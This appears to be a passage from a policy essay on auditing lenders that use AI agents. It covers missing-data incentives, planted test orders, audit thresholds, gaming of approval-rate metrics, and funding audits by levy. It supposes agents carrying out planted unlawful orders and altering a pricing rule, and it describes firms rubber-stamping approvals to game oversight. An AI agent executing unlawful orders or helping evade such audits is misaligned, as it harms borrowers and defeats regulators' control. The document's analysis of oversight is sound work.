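A missing figure is also evidence of a bad reading, because firms with something to hide have more reason to withhold it. Suppose ten of 100 lenders have a bad reading. Six of those ten don't report it, and five of the other 90 don't report theirs because their systems failed. Of the 11 lenders that don't report, six (55%) have a bad reading, compared with 10% of all lenders.

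Counting missing data as a bad reading removes the incentive to withhold it, and both banking law and the proposal for comprehension audits do something similar. The FDIC may take over a bank for concealing its records or refusing an inspection, among other grounds. If a comprehension audit cannot take place in time, Bodkin and colleagues would restrict the work as if the audit had been failed, but only until it takes place. The same leniency would suit a lender whose systems really had broken down. It would report monthly or face an audit until it supplied the figures, but it would not lose its licence.

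After receiving the figures, the regulator sends an auditor to the lender. She first checks the disclosure lag, which may have risen only because the lender searched its old logs and found past incidents. Eight incidents reported after five days and two old ones reported after 180 would give an average lag of 40 days. If all ten took about 40 days, someone is delaying the reports.

She then plants 20 unlawful orders that appear to come from management and involve fictitious applicants. If the agents or the staff refuse nearly all of them, and she can reconstruct the 800 unapproved actions from the records, the lender's safeguards may be better than routine approval. The regulator could then close the case and record why. If the agents carry out all 20 orders, the lender must restore sign-offs and remove the agents' permission to change the pricing rule. Approving another 800 actions a month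 at 15 minutes each would take 200 hours, slightly more than one full-time employee works, and a lender with 50 employees can spare that time.

### Thresholds nobody can prove

Nobody knows whether 50% approval is safe. A rate of 40% might be fine at one lender and 90% dangerous at another. Bodkin and colleagues raise this objection to automation metrics in general, asking what value would show that the risk was excessive. They also quote an AI researcher from a survey on red lines for automated research: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk that worries people.

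This is a good reason not to close a firm over a single number, but a much weaker reason not to inspect it. An audit threshold only has to pick out firms that deserve a look more often than chance would. The regulator can base it on each firm's own past readings, as the economists did with currency crises, and revise it every year using what the audits found. It should announce each revision before it sees the next readings, or firms will suspect it of choosing the threshold to catch particular ones.

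Without a set threshold, officials still have to decide when to act, and the experience with Silicon Valley Bank suggests that they tend to decide late when they judge case by case.

### Gaming and false alarms

Once a measurement has consequences, firms have a reason to improve the number without improving what it is supposed to measure. The approval rate is especially easy to manipulate. To raise it from 20% to 50% of 1,000 actions, the lender needs 300 more approvals, which one employee could click through in 25 minutes at five seconds each. The lender could also split a $12,000 loan into two $6,000 loans so that neither counts as consequential.

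A regulator can make the measures harder to manipulate by keeping part of the test unpredictable. If an auditor plants a loan that the lender's reviewers should refuse, clicking quickly will not help the lender. The regulator can also compare figures across all lenders. If 30 report approval rates between 50% and 52% and only three report rates between 48% and 50%, some of the 30 are probably managing their rates to stay above 50%. Adding up each borrower's loans from the bank's records would expose the split loans.

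People can study for an oral examination too, so Bodkin and colleagues would give a team too little notice to cram and ask what it understood when it approved the work. They also want audits to be blameless, so that admitting ignorance doesn't hurt anyone's performance review. That would probably help, but only partly, because a failed audit still holds up the whole team's release and colleagues may resent whoever gave the wrong answer.

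Firms are most tempted to game an indicator when setting off an alarm is expensive, and expensive false alarms also discourage useful automation. A firm like the careful automator may serve borrowers faster and make fewer mistakes than one that refuses to use agents, but it may not expand its use of agents if it expects an audit bill each time. One remedy is to spread the cost across all lenders. Suppose 20 of 100 lenders set off an alarm, 15 of them falsely, and each audit costs $50,000. Charging each audited lender would cost the 15 falsely flagged lenders $750,000 in total. A levy on all 100 would cost each of them $10,000 and leave a lender with little financial reason to avoid an audit.

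### Regulators that cannot act, or do not

A trigger works only if the person who must respond has the power to act. Sometimes an agency has the legal power but has never written the rules to use it. A later GAO review, as Banking Dive reports, found that the Federal Reserve had no enforceable standards on corporate governance and risk management, although a law allowed it to write them. GAO thought this "may have contributed to delays" in acting against Silicon Valley Bank. The review also covered a separate law, which Congress intended to make financial institutions fix problems earlier. Federal Reserve officials said that other rules achieved much of what Congress intended, but acknowledged that substantive parts of the law remained unimplemented, according to Reg Report's *Weaknesses in process for escalating supervisory concerns need to be addressed* (2024).

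The lender's regulator is comparatively well placed, because it can demand records and withdraw a licence. Many firms that use AI agents, such as marketing agencies and software companies, have no equivalent regulator. A legislature could give one agency the power to order audits of any firm whose agents take more than a certain number of consequential actions. The agency would also need enough auditors, because a threshold that requires 100 audits a year is unworkable if the agency can complete only ten.

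Private contracts could cover some of the remaining firms. Banks often lend on condition that a borrower keeps its debts below a set level, and may demand repayment if it doesn't. The bank that funds the lender could add a similar condition, such as a minimum approval rate for consequential actions, and require an outside audit if the lender falls below it. The bank could enforce this without a new law. But it would mainly care about getting its money back, and an unlawful pricing rule that raised the lender's income might make repayment more likely.
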